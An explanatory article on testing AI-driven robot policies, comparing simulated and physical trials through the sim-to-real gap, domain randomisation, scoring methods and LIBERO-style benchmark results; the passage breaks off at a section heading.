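# Testing AI-driven robots: why simulation is not enough and what physical trials add

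## What a robot policy is and how it is tested

A robot policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. For a long time, robot learning meant training a separate policy for every robot, task and room. Since 2023, companies and universities have been building policies that handle many tasks, and some of these can clean homes that were not in their training data. Anyone who builds or buys such a policy needs to know how often it works. They can test it on a simulated robot, which is cheap, or on a physical one, which is slow, and the two kinds of test often give different results.

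### From a camera image to a moving arm

Suppose a two-armed robot stands at a kitchen table. On the table are a cup and a dish rack, and the robot's instruction is to put the cup in the rack. The policy receives that sentence, the current pictures from the robot's cameras and a reading of the robot's own position. From these it computes the next short stretch of movement. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write this as

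π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ] and Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …].

oₜ is all the information the policy receives at time t: the images I, the instruction ℓ and the state q of the robot's own body. Aₜ is a "chunk" of several future actions. The vertical bar marks π as a probability distribution, so the same scene can lead to somewhat different movements on different runs, which is one reason a single attempt is weak evidence of how well the policy works.

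*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy from the Toyota Research Institute that takes up to six camera images and one instruction and puts out 16 successive targets for the arms. Each target is a row of 20 numbers, ten per arm: three for the gripper's position, six for its orientation and one for how far it opens. The robot carries out the first eight targets and drops the rest, and the policy computes again from fresh images. At ten steps a second, the robot gets a new plan roughly every 0.8 seconds. A conventional controller converts each gripper target into joint movements and keeps the arms from colliding. Putting the cup in the rack takes many such rounds. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the next images show it, and the policy may or may not correct the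 error.

The Toyota policy learned from demonstrations, most of which people recorded by teleoperation (controlling a robot at a distance). Some policies learn only one task this way. A generalist policy is meant to carry out many tasks in many places from instructions in ordinary language. Generalist policies are usually vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers normally start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), an earlier review, excludes models that only choose from ready-made skills from its definition of a VLA.

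Google built the first VLA, RT-2, in 2023. The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes how it worked in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026). For each camera image, the model produced a row of numbers for the gripper's next position, angle and opening. The arm moved a few inches, the model got a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task. To train the model, Google's staff teleoperated 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations. In one trial, RT-2 moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who did not appear in the robot data. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. One of them, π0.5, released by the company Physical Intelligence in 2025, appears in many tests because other teams still use it as a base for their own policies.

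### One test of the cup task

Someone first has to define the task by deciding which cups count, where on the table they may stand, how much clutter there is, and whether a cup lying on its side in the rack is a success. These decisions fix a range of starting arrangements. A trial is one attempt at one task from one such arrangement, either on a real robot (a physical trial) or in a simulator (a simulated trial). The Toyota team ran 50 physical trials for each combination of task, policy and test condition. Some conditions matched the training data, and others introduced unfamiliar objects or a different robot station.

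Before each physical trial, an operator arranges the scene. In the Toyota laboratory, the operator viewed a live camera image laid over a reference image and moved the objects until the two matched. This works well for flat objects, but tall ones look distorted in the overlay. Operators sometimes misplaced an object, left one out, or used a similar but wrong one. Once the scene is ready, the operator starts the policy and watches. Operators were instructed to stop a trial only when the robot had succeeded, done something dangerous, or made no progress for a while.

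Scoring comes next. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot fully completed the task. It treats a robot that drops the cup at the edge of the rack exactly like a robot that never moves, so many testers also compute a progress score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for stages completed. The scorer answers a list of yes/no questions. For the task of placing a marker in a cup, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleEvals*, use three: did the robot grasp the marker, did it pick the marker up, and did the marker end up in the cup? With M questions and mᵢ of them answered "yes" in trial i, the score over n trials is

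progress score = (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ / M).

Success rate and progress score can rank policies in opposite orders. Say the cup task has four stages (grip, lift, carry, place) and each of two policies gets ten trials. Policy A completes four trials, drops the cup just before the last stage in another four, and never grips it in two. Its success rate is 40% and its progress score is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.7. Policy B completes five trials and does nothing in the other five, so its success rate is 50% and its progress score is 0.5. Which is better depends on whether the buyer wants finished work now or a promising base for more training. The two measures also differed in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where π0.5 finished none of ten trials of filling a pen holder on a physical robot but still earned 0.28 for partial progress.

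Human scorers make mistakes too. At Toyota, people who had not run the trials rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 trials. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases and with the answers to individual questions in 6.3%.

After each trial is scored, the operator puts the cup back or sets out the next arrangement, and the procedure starts again. Some tasks are harder to reset because they use up materials. Slicing an apple, for example, requires a new apple for each trial.

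### The same test in a simulator

A physics simulator is a program that computes motion and contact from equations and draws what the robot's cameras would see. The policy receives these images instead of photographs, and its commands move simulated arms. Barreiros and colleagues also built simulated scenes, including one with mugs, plates and a dish-drying rack. A random seed determines how the objects are arranged, so nobody has to reset the scene by hand. A timer ends the trial, and a short piece of code checks for success, for example by testing whether the centre of an apple is within a small distance of the centre of a bin.

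The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on a physical robot. Researchers measure it by running the same policies both ways and comparing the scores or the rankings. In two of the three tasks that the Toyota team ran both ways, every policy succeeded more often on the physical robot, although one would expect the opposite because nothing in the simulated world is uncertain. In one of those tasks, turning a mug the right way up, the gap probably came from the time limit. Operators had let slow robots finish, while the simulator cut them off. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the physical recordings, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. So a gap can come from the rules of the test as well as from the physics. The team could not explain the gap in the other task, which involved a kiwi.

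### Why a computer cannot simply check the answer

A chess program can work out the position after a move exactly, because the rules of chess define it completely. A proof checker such as Lean goes through a formal mathematical proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. Software tests can miss a bug, but they run the real program. In each case, the thing being checked is already in the computer, whereas a robot putting a cup in a rack is a physical event, so someone has to run the robot and look at the result.

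*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and gives several reasons why judging it is difficult. Cameras and other sensors give an imperfect view of whether the task succeeded, and each physical trial takes real time. A verdict at the end may come too late, because one wrong movement can already have broken something. A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out degrees of progress, safety and quality. The method closest to a software test is a true/false check on where everything ended up. The paper lists this method as available only in simulation, where the program has the exact position of every object because it placed them.

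Software can do some of the grading. Sandhu and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, gave videos of physical trials to a general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, which answered the yes/no questions. It agreed with human graders on 90.7% of 1,454 judgements. When it erred, it more often gave credit the robot had not earned, typically because something blocked the camera's view or depth was hard to judge. A better grader would save more scoring time, but a robot would still have to perform each trial.

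### What a trial costs

On NVIDIA's robots, conventional testing ran at 14.8 trials an hour per robot station and took about four hours of active human work per 100 trials. Comparing two policies on 20 tasks, with 50 trials per policy on each task, takes 2,000 trials. At those rates, that is about 135 hours on one station and 80 hours of human work. Well-organised benches are faster. Chen and colleagues fixed the positions of robots, cameras and lights and ran 180 trials in 202 minutes, including resets; ten trials of hanging up mugs took 9.2 minutes. Three people then scored each recording separately.

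Resetting the scene between trials takes most of the labour. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which describes a bank of cheap robot arms working in parallel, identifies it as the main remaining manual step. Benchmarks shared by several laboratories get more trials done, but *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) points out that they do not reduce the work per trial, because a person still has to prepare each one. One remedy is to train a second policy to reset the scene, as *AutoEval* (2025) did with about 100 demonstrations of resetting. Sandhu and colleagues skipped the reset altogether by starting each new task from the arrangement the last one left. That raised the pace to 23 trials an hour and cut active human work to five minutes per 100 trials. The method gives up control over the starting arrangement, and the team presents it as a complement to controlled tests.

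Simulation makes it easier to run large numbers of trials. The Toyota study included 1,800 physical trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The RoboDojo simulator runs 80 different scenes at once on eight graphics cards. With π0.5 in control, it computed 1.64 million time steps in just over seven hours. That is about 18 hours of robot time at 25 steps a second, the rate used to record the benchmark's demonstrations. The speed-up over a single real robot is fairly modest, at about two and a half times. The larger saving is that simulation doesn't need an operator standing by, and a laboratory that wants results sooner can rent more graphics cards far more easily than it can find more robots and operators.

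### How robots are controlled at the end of 2026

General language models, which also write essays and software, now compete with dedicated VLAs. In 2022, Google's SayCan used one to break a chore into steps but left the movements to other software. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify the gripper's positions itself. According to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), it briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised robot models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from October and November, plan the task and then write and run control code. Given the cup, such a model might write a few lines of code that find it in the image and send the gripper there, whereas a VLA would output the movements directly.

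General models are slow at controlling robots. Astra pauses for seconds at a time between movements, and it is far too large to run on board a robot. A simulator can pause while the model computes, but a real cup keeps sliding, so the delay may hardly show in a simulated test. Some teams mix the two approaches. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a simulated housework competition. The entry gives 14 tasks to an Astra-based agent and uses a policy built on π0.5 as its learned controller. For testing, the policy is the whole system, including the language model, the code it writes and any smaller network it calls.

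This pace makes testing harder. A success rate applies only to the version of the policy that was tested, and Astra, Argon and Hydrogen all arrived within about three months. Much of the early evidence about Astra consisted of demos posted online. In one, from an OpenAI robotics employee, Astra painted the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Such demos show that a policy can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. Each new model needs its own trials to measure that, and developers who cannot wait for physical trials will rely on simulators. As policies become good enough for people to put them to work, a wrong estimate of how often they fail also has more serious consequences.

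## Why simulation alone cannot establish how a robot will perform

A simulator computes what would happen if its equations, and the numbers its builders chose for them, were right. More computing cannot show whether they are right for a particular kitchen table, because that requires evidence from the table itself. Any errors matter because they can be large, or can start small and grow.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, write the problem down formally. A real robot in state s that takes action a reaches a new state s′ with probability T_real(s′ | s, a). A simulator uses an approximation, T_sim(s′ | s, a), and another approximation for what the cameras see. The difference between the two worlds is the reality gap. If J is the expected score of a policy π in each world, the sim-to-real gap is

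|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|.

A large reality gap doesn't always produce a large sim-to-real gap. If the robot sets a cup down gently before letting go, the table's friction hardly matters, so the simulated friction can be quite wrong without changing the score.

### Where simulators go wrong

Physical contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. When a gripper closes on a cup, the surfaces deform slightly, and within a fraction of a second they may stick, slip or separate. To run quickly, most simulators reduce this to forces at a few points and a simplified friction rule. They also use simplified shapes to detect collisions and advance time in small steps. Aljalbout and colleagues list the resulting errors, including unstable grasps and forces that no real object would produce.

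Even a good friction rule needs the right number. Suppose an object leaves the gripper at 0.5 m/s and slides across a table until friction stops it. It travels

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². With μ = 0.5 the object slides 25 mm, and with μ = 0.4 it slides 32 mm. If it has to stop within 5 mm of a mark, and the developer chose the release speed in a simulator with μ = 0.5, the object will miss on a table where μ is 0.4. Every simulated trial would have succeeded, because every one of them used the same wrong number.

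Measuring friction helps less than one would hope. Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, analysed recordings of a robot arm that pushed an object 150 mm across a surface, 2,000 times on each of four materials. Every push was the same relative to the object, yet the object's final position varied widely. Most of this variation arose because friction depended on the direction of sliding, and the object started each push at a different angle on the surface. Once they accounted for that angle, the outcome was close to predictable. On two of the plastics, though, friction also drifted, probably because hundreds of pushes had worn the surface. A good model of friction is therefore possible, but it needs measurements of that particular surface and becomes less accurate as the surface is used. A camera also cannot show how the object's weight presses on the table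 across its underside. *A Data-Efficient Approach to Precise and Controlled Pushing* (2018) explains that the motion depends on this pressure distribution, which is usually unknown.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Most robot simulators treat objects, and the robot itself, as perfectly rigid, but a sponge squashes and a long arm bends and vibrates under load. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, gives a rope, a half-full glass of wine and a balloon as examples of objects that nobody can yet simulate accurately enough to train a robot model. In turbulent fluids, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, so even perfect equations would not reproduce a particular splash.

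The policy also depends on its sensor readings. Simulators commonly add random noise of a fixed size to each reading, but real errors vary with temperature, lighting, movement and the surface in view, and they tend to persist from one moment to the next. Depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects, which is often where a gripper has to aim. Simpler rendering programs leave out lens flare and the distortion from camera movement. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which changes of lighting and camera position cut success rates by 30–50%, and in some comparisons visual mismatch has mattered more than physics mismatch.

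Many simulated motors deliver the commanded force at once, but real motors respond with a delay. Their gears also have some play, called backlash, and the manufacturer's control software may filter the command before it reaches the motor. A gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 10 mm during a 20-millisecond delay, which is twice the tolerance in the sliding example. Any time the policy needs to respond adds to that distance.

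A robot's hardware changes with use. Joints loosen, motors heat up, and a battery under heavy load supplies less voltage, which reduces the force the motors can produce. A simulated robot normally stays in the same condition however many trials it runs.

According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, developers can often remove errors in the robot's shape, joint limits and calibration by careful modelling, but errors in delay, backlash, friction and deformation are harder to remove because current simulators only partly capture these effects.

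A simulator can include only what its programmers think of. It may leave out a person reaching across the table, or a boundary where a safety system stops the real arm. Often the omission is mundane. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which ran policies on matching simulated and physical tasks, the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. GR00T N1.7, a policy from NVIDIA, put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated trials but three of nine physical ones. A simulation's scoring rule can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated check that accepts a part because it was inserted to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

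### How small errors add up

If a robot must complete ten stages to finish a task, and each stage succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰. That is 82% when p is 98%, and 60% when p is 95%. A simulator that puts the success rate of each stage at 98% when the real rate is 95% therefore overestimates the success rate of the task by 22 percentage points.

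This calculation assumes that one failure ends the trial. A policy that notices a dropped cup and picks it up again does much better. With one full retry at every stage, the two success rates rise to 99.6% and 97.5%, a difference of only 2.1 percentage points. But *Physical AI* warns that feedback can also make errors worse. A slightly wrong movement can put the robot in a position that its training barely covered, which makes the next command more likely to be wrong and can move the robot even further from what it was trained on. Whether feedback helps or hurts depends on the policy and the task. Recoveries that work in simulation may also rely on physics that the simulator gets wrong, such as a cup that stays still while the gripper tries again.

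### Early experiments on the reality gap

Researchers in evolutionary robotics encountered these problems in the early 1990s. They started with a population of random control programs, scored each one, bred new programs from the better ones, and repeated the process for many generations. This took too long on physical robots, so simulation was the obvious alternative. But in 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave so differently from simulated ones.

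In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested how closely a robot's behaviour matched its simulation. They used a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, and built a simulator from measurements of its sensors and motors. In the simulator, they evolved small neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. They did this with no random noise, with the amount measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. Each combination of task and noise level had five runs, making 30 in all. The team then loaded the evolved networks onto the physical robot and scored the match between its behaviour and the simulation out of ten.

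| Noise in the simulator | Match, avoiding obstacles | Match, seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave these marks by eye over only five runs, so the exact differences mean little, but the individual failures are more interesting. In simulation without noise, one network learned to turn exactly 90 degrees at every corner and circled the arena indefinitely, which earned a high score. Real turns are never exactly 90 degrees, so the physical robot's path drifted, and it ran into things because the network ignored the sensors on one side. With too much noise in the simulator, a light-seeking network got stuck whenever it faced the lamp directly, and only the extra noise pushed it forward again. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and made little progress.

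Brooks's near certainty was too strong, because with measured noise Jakobi and colleagues got some behaviours that looked almost identical in simulation and on the real robot. But the Khepera is unusually easy to simulate, and they expected their approach to become less practical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complex. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (1998) later reported better transfer with a noise model in which the errors of different sensors were partly correlated.

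### Why training finds a simulator's errors

Any method that searches for a high score in a simulator will tend to find behaviours that the simulator overrates, as happened with the network with the 90-degree turns. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* describes a more recent case from navigation, where policies learned shortcuts through space that a real robot cannot cross.

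 That 2026 paper takes the example from work that Kadian and colleagues published in 2020.

The effect doesn't even need a biased simulator. Imagine ten policies that all truly succeed 60% of the time, and a simulator whose score for each is off by a random amount, typically ten points, as often too high as too low. On average the simulator is right. But a developer who picks the policy with the best simulated score will, on average, see about 75%, and will get 60% on the robot. In symbols, if Ĵ is the simulated score and J the true one, then

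E[max Ĵ(π)] ≥ max J(π),

where E is the average over the simulator's possible errors and each maximum runs over the available policies. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the difference simulation optimisation bias. It applies with special force to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial, error and reward, which in effect compares an enormous number of policies.

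The argument is weaker for the many VLAs that learn mainly from demonstrations on physical robots, because they have had less opportunity to exploit a simulator. But it applies again when a developer compares twenty versions of such a policy in simulation and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Why checking a simulator takes a physical robot

To find out how far T_sim is from T_real, someone has to observe the real robot. A common method is to record its actions and the states it passes through, replay the same actions in the simulator, and compute

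replay error = (1/T) × Σ ‖s_sim,t − s_real,t‖²,

the average squared distance between simulated and real states over T time steps. Half of the data in this formula comes from a physical machine. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) describes how a team adjusted two popular simulators until they reproduced the movements of a real robot, which the team had recorded with motion-capture cameras. The adjusted settings did better than generic ones.

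More detailed physics does not replace such measurements. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) found that robot navigation policies trained in a simpler simulator transferred better to the real world. A detailed simulator also models the low-level control of the robot's movements, and a policy learns to compensate for quirks in that model. If the real robot has different quirks, this compensation makes the policy perform worse. Agreement between two simulators is also weak evidence, because both may make the same error, such as modeling a sponge as a rigid block.

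Formal proof has the same limit. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which is about software, distinguishes the actual conditions in which a program will run from a model of those conditions. A machine-checked proof can establish that the program meets its requirements in every case the model allows, but not that the model matches the world. One could correctly prove in Lean that the sliding object stops after 25 mm when μ = 0.5, but the object would still slide 32 mm on the other table.

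### Doyle's catch

Better simulators may not solve this problem. David Alderson and the control engineer John Doyle wrote in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (2010) that simulation tools had made it relatively easy "to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". The safety researcher David Woods later named this difficulty Doyle's catch. Unlike Brooks's concern about crude simulators, Doyle's catch applies to good ones, because a better tool makes an idealised demonstration easier to produce and more convincing without making real conditions any less messy.

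Alderson and Doyle's 2007 paper on large networks such as the internet, *Can Complexity Science Support the Engineering of Critical Network Infrastructures?*, defines a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. This definition also works well for robots. The claim "this policy is robust" is therefore incomplete until someone names the disturbances, and a simulator can apply only those that somebody has programmed. Alderson and Doyle also argue that making a system work under ideal conditions usually takes a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it robust. If that holds for robots, a high simulated success rate may come early in a project, with most of the engineering still to do.

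### Walking robots are the best counterexample

Legged robots seem to contradict much of this. In 2025 the company Figure trained a humanoid robot's walking policy in simulation, which gave it years' worth of practice in a few hours. According to Lee, a physical robot then walked using the policy "with no tweaks or changes". *Learning Terrain-Adaptive Locomotion with Agile Behaviors by Imitating Animals* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that learned in simulation from the recorded movements of a Labrador and then climbed real stairs at 1.1 m/s. In *ZSL-RPPO* (2024), Zhao, Wu and colleagues ran simulation-trained policies without further training on two models of four-legged robot, over slippery surfaces, grass and stairs.

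Walking is not physically simple, either. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review of two-legged walking, notes that even small errors in friction, ground stiffness or terrain can destabilise a gait that worked in simulation. The policies cope largely because of domain randomisation, which means training across many simulated worlds with different physics. Developers draw a set of settings ξ (friction, the robot's mass, motor delays, sensor noise and so on) at random from a chosen range, and look for the policy with the best average score:

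π* = argmax over π of E[J(π, ξ)].

A trick that works only at one value of friction scores badly in most of the simulated worlds, so training is less likely to settle on it. If real conditions fall within the simulated range, they amount to one more variation. Terrain can vary too. In *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025), simulated robots practised on slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles, each at ten levels of difficulty. A robot moved up a level when it earned 80% of the maximum reward for following its commanded speed and dropped back if it earned less than 25%. None of these simulated worlds has to be accurate. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) points out that deliberately "wrong" but varied simulators have driven much of the progress in this area.

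### Why the method works less well for handling objects

The sliding object shows where domain randomisation works and where it fails. Suppose the target is 25 mm away, with a tolerance of 5 mm, and friction may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5. An object released at 0.47 m/s slides about 28 mm at the lowest friction and 23 mm at the highest, so this speed always works, and randomised training could find it. If friction instead ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, an object released at any given speed slides twice as far at the lowest friction as at the highest. The tolerance only allows slides of 20 to 30 mm, so no single speed works, and the robot has to sense the friction or move objects without sliding them.

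Randomisation works only if some behaviour succeeds across the whole range of simulated conditions. Walking often allows this, because a robot can lift its feet higher than necessary, and if a foot lands two centimetres off, the next step can make up for it. A plug that is two centimetres from its socket, however, does not go in. The ground is also simpler than most objects. Brian Machado, head of the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Lee's colleague Kai Williams that "the floor doesn't do anything", whereas a hammer shifts in the hand with every blow. Randomisation also normally varies the numbers in a simulator's equations without adding physics that the equations lack, so trying a thousand friction values will not make a simulated rigid block deform like a sponge.

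Lee distinguishes walking from handling a little too sharply. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that a robot hand learned in simulation to grasp objects with controlled force and did so on hardware without retraining. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes another transfer to a robot hand with touch sensors, and shows how much physical work a policy trained in simulation can require. The simulator's estimates of sideways force at the fingertips were unreliable, so the team discarded them and used only the contact information they trusted. They measured the delay of the touch sensors on the real hand, added it to the simulator, and tuned the simulated motors and touch readings against recordings from the hardware.

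The walking results do not refute the case for physical testing, since Figure had to run its policy on a robot to learn that it worked. The simulated score alone could not distinguish it from a policy that would fall over. *LoComposition* (2026) compared two policies for a four-legged Unitree Go2, one trained with a penalty for using energy and one without. The policy without the penalty mastered harder terrain in simulation. On the physical robot, both policies succeeded in all five trials on flat ground, but the one without the penalty used about twice as much energy and failed all five trials on a course with two raised platforms and a ramp. Delay was one likely cause. When the team added a 20-millisecond delay to the simulator, the error in walking speed rose from 0.17 to 0.47 for the policy without the penalty, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 for the other. Each condition had only five trials,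 but the simulated ranking clearly did not carry over to the robot, and the team had no reason to look for the cause until the physical trials.

### What follows for testing

A simulated success rate needs a physical check before anyone relies on it to describe a real robot. The rate may be right, but more simulated trials cannot establish whether it is. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated trials. The 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time, extends less than one percentage point either side of 80%. But the true value here is the success rate in the simulator. If the physical rate is 65%, another million simulated trials will only give a more precise estimate of the simulator's rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) therefore rules out rigorous statistical conclusions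 about real performance from simulation alone, while accepting that simulated and real results often correlate well.

A tester also cannot correct simulated results by subtracting a safety margin, because the size and direction of the error vary with the simulator, the task and the policy. In *SO-101 Bench*, every policy did better in simulation than in physical trials, by 9 to 31 points, and the paper recommends reading simulated success rates as an upper bound. In most of the Toyota team's paired tasks, however, simulation underestimated real performance.

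Simulation is still useful. A simulated trial can expose a policy that confuses left and right, or crashes when the cup is missing, without any risk to a robot. It can also repeat exactly the same scene for two policies, which no physical laboratory can quite do. Once physical trials have shown that a simulator's scores track real ones for a certain kind of task, developers have good grounds to use it for many more trials of that kind, but not of other kinds. A simulator that predicts well how a robot handles dry mugs on a wooden table may still be badly wrong about wet plates.

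## Tests run only in simulation

Many published success rates for robot policies come from tests run only in simulation. These rates are enough to compare policies under the same simulated conditions. Whether they indicate how a policy performs in other conditions depends largely on how closely the test scenes resemble the training data. If the scenes and the data are nearly identical, a policy can score close to 100% and still fail when an object, such as a cup, is in a new position.

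### How LIBERO works

The most widely used benchmark for VLAs is LIBERO, released in 2023 to study how robots learn one task after another. It has 130 simulated tasks with teleoperated demonstrations, but VLA developers normally use only 40, in four groups of ten that *DIVA* (2026) describes. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must pick out an object by its position, for example one of two identical bowls. LIBERO-Object changes the object to pick up, and LIBERO-Goal changes the goal while the scene stays the same. LIBERO-Long has tasks with several steps.

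A developer trains a policy on the demonstrations for these tasks and then runs it on the same tasks in the same simulator, usually 50 times per task. Strong policies now score well above 90%, which makes them hard to tell apart. Even with 2,000 trials per policy, a difference between 97% and 98% barely exceeds what chance would explain.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, set out what changes between training and testing. They describe a task by its instruction l, its visual surroundings W, its objects O, the objects' starting arrangement R₀ and the rule for success G. In LIBERO,

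l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G,

where the prime marks the test version. Only R₀ changes, and often by too little to see. A policy that memorised one movement for each scene could therefore do very well. A score of 97% does show that the policy has learned the demonstrated tasks, and a policy that cannot manage even that is probably not worth putting on a robot.

### What happens when the scene changes

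Besides the starting arrangement, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects and the instruction. One task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still picked up the dressing.

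They also moved the target object. The success rates of two older VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while π0.5 still succeeded in some trials up to about 0.4. With moved objects in LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials and the other two in none. The models' ordinary LIBERO scores had not indicated such a large difference.

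Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven features of the test one at a time. These are the success rates, in percent, for three of the ten policies they tested:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
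| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, but that is debatable for the camera, which some tests moved to twice its original distance from the scene or far around to one side. A factory that bolts its camera in place may never face such changes. A different starting pose for the arm is much more ordinary, and it hurt the performance of two of these three policies even more than the camera changes did.

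Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success relatively little, even though the policy did not understand language well. Its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed when the instruction was blank, but fell almost to zero when the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. This is likely because the picture alone was enough to identify the task in training, so the policy had little need to learn from the words. Still, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-MOR* that adding distracting content to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.4% of its normal level.

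Training on more varied scenes improves scores. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional demonstrations from altered scenes, and its overall score on their benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reported overall scores of 87.8% for a new policy and about 86% for π0.5, so the criticism that policies memorise applies more to those of early 2025 than to the best current ones. But Fei and colleagues made their extra training data with the same software as the test. If other developers do the same, training and test scenes will become alike again, and a high LIBERO-Plus score could become as uninformative as a high LIBERO score.

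Current policies still have many weaknesses. LIBERO-MOR, from November 2026, adds 22 kinds of disturbance to the standard tasks, including blurred images, delayed commands and missing readings of the arm's position. Seven policies succeeded in 79–97% of undisturbed trials but only 40–63% of disturbed ones. The best, π0.5, fell from 97% to 63%. The 63% is an average over disturbances that the researchers chose, ten of them visual, so it doesn't predict how often π0.5 would succeed in a real kitchen.

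### RoboLab: trained on real data, tested in simulation

Another way to prevent memorisation is to keep the test simulator out of training. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested five policies trained on DROID, a large collection of demonstrations on physical robot arms. The benchmark has 120 tabletop tasks, such as putting certain objects in a bin, with ten trials of each. π0.5 came first with a success rate of 28.0% and a progress score of 0.43. π0-FAST came second with a success rate of 15.5%, and the other three were below 8%. When the instructions for the same tasks were vaguer, π0.5's success rate fell to 15.3%.

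A low score here may mean that the policy cannot do the tasks, or that it handles simulated images poorly because they look different from the photographs in its training data. Yang and colleagues accept that some visual difference remains, but it is unlikely to be the main problem for π0.5. On two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 85–100% of trials under unfamiliar lighting, backgrounds and table surfaces. Shifting the camera on the robot's wrist reduced the success rate to 60%.

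RoboLab ranks four of the policies in the same order as RoboArena, a benchmark on physical robots. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random ordering of four policies would match one time in 24. It also doesn't show whether the 28% figure is accurate.

Scoring errors and small samples also make simulation results uncertain. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* (2026), a blog post about RoboLab, describes a robot that had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It did so but also put in an orange, and the program still counted the trial as a success. According to the post, if a policy succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 trials, it narrows to 88.0–91.8%. For a single RoboLab task with ten trials, the margin is about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near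 50%.

### Language models and the paused clock

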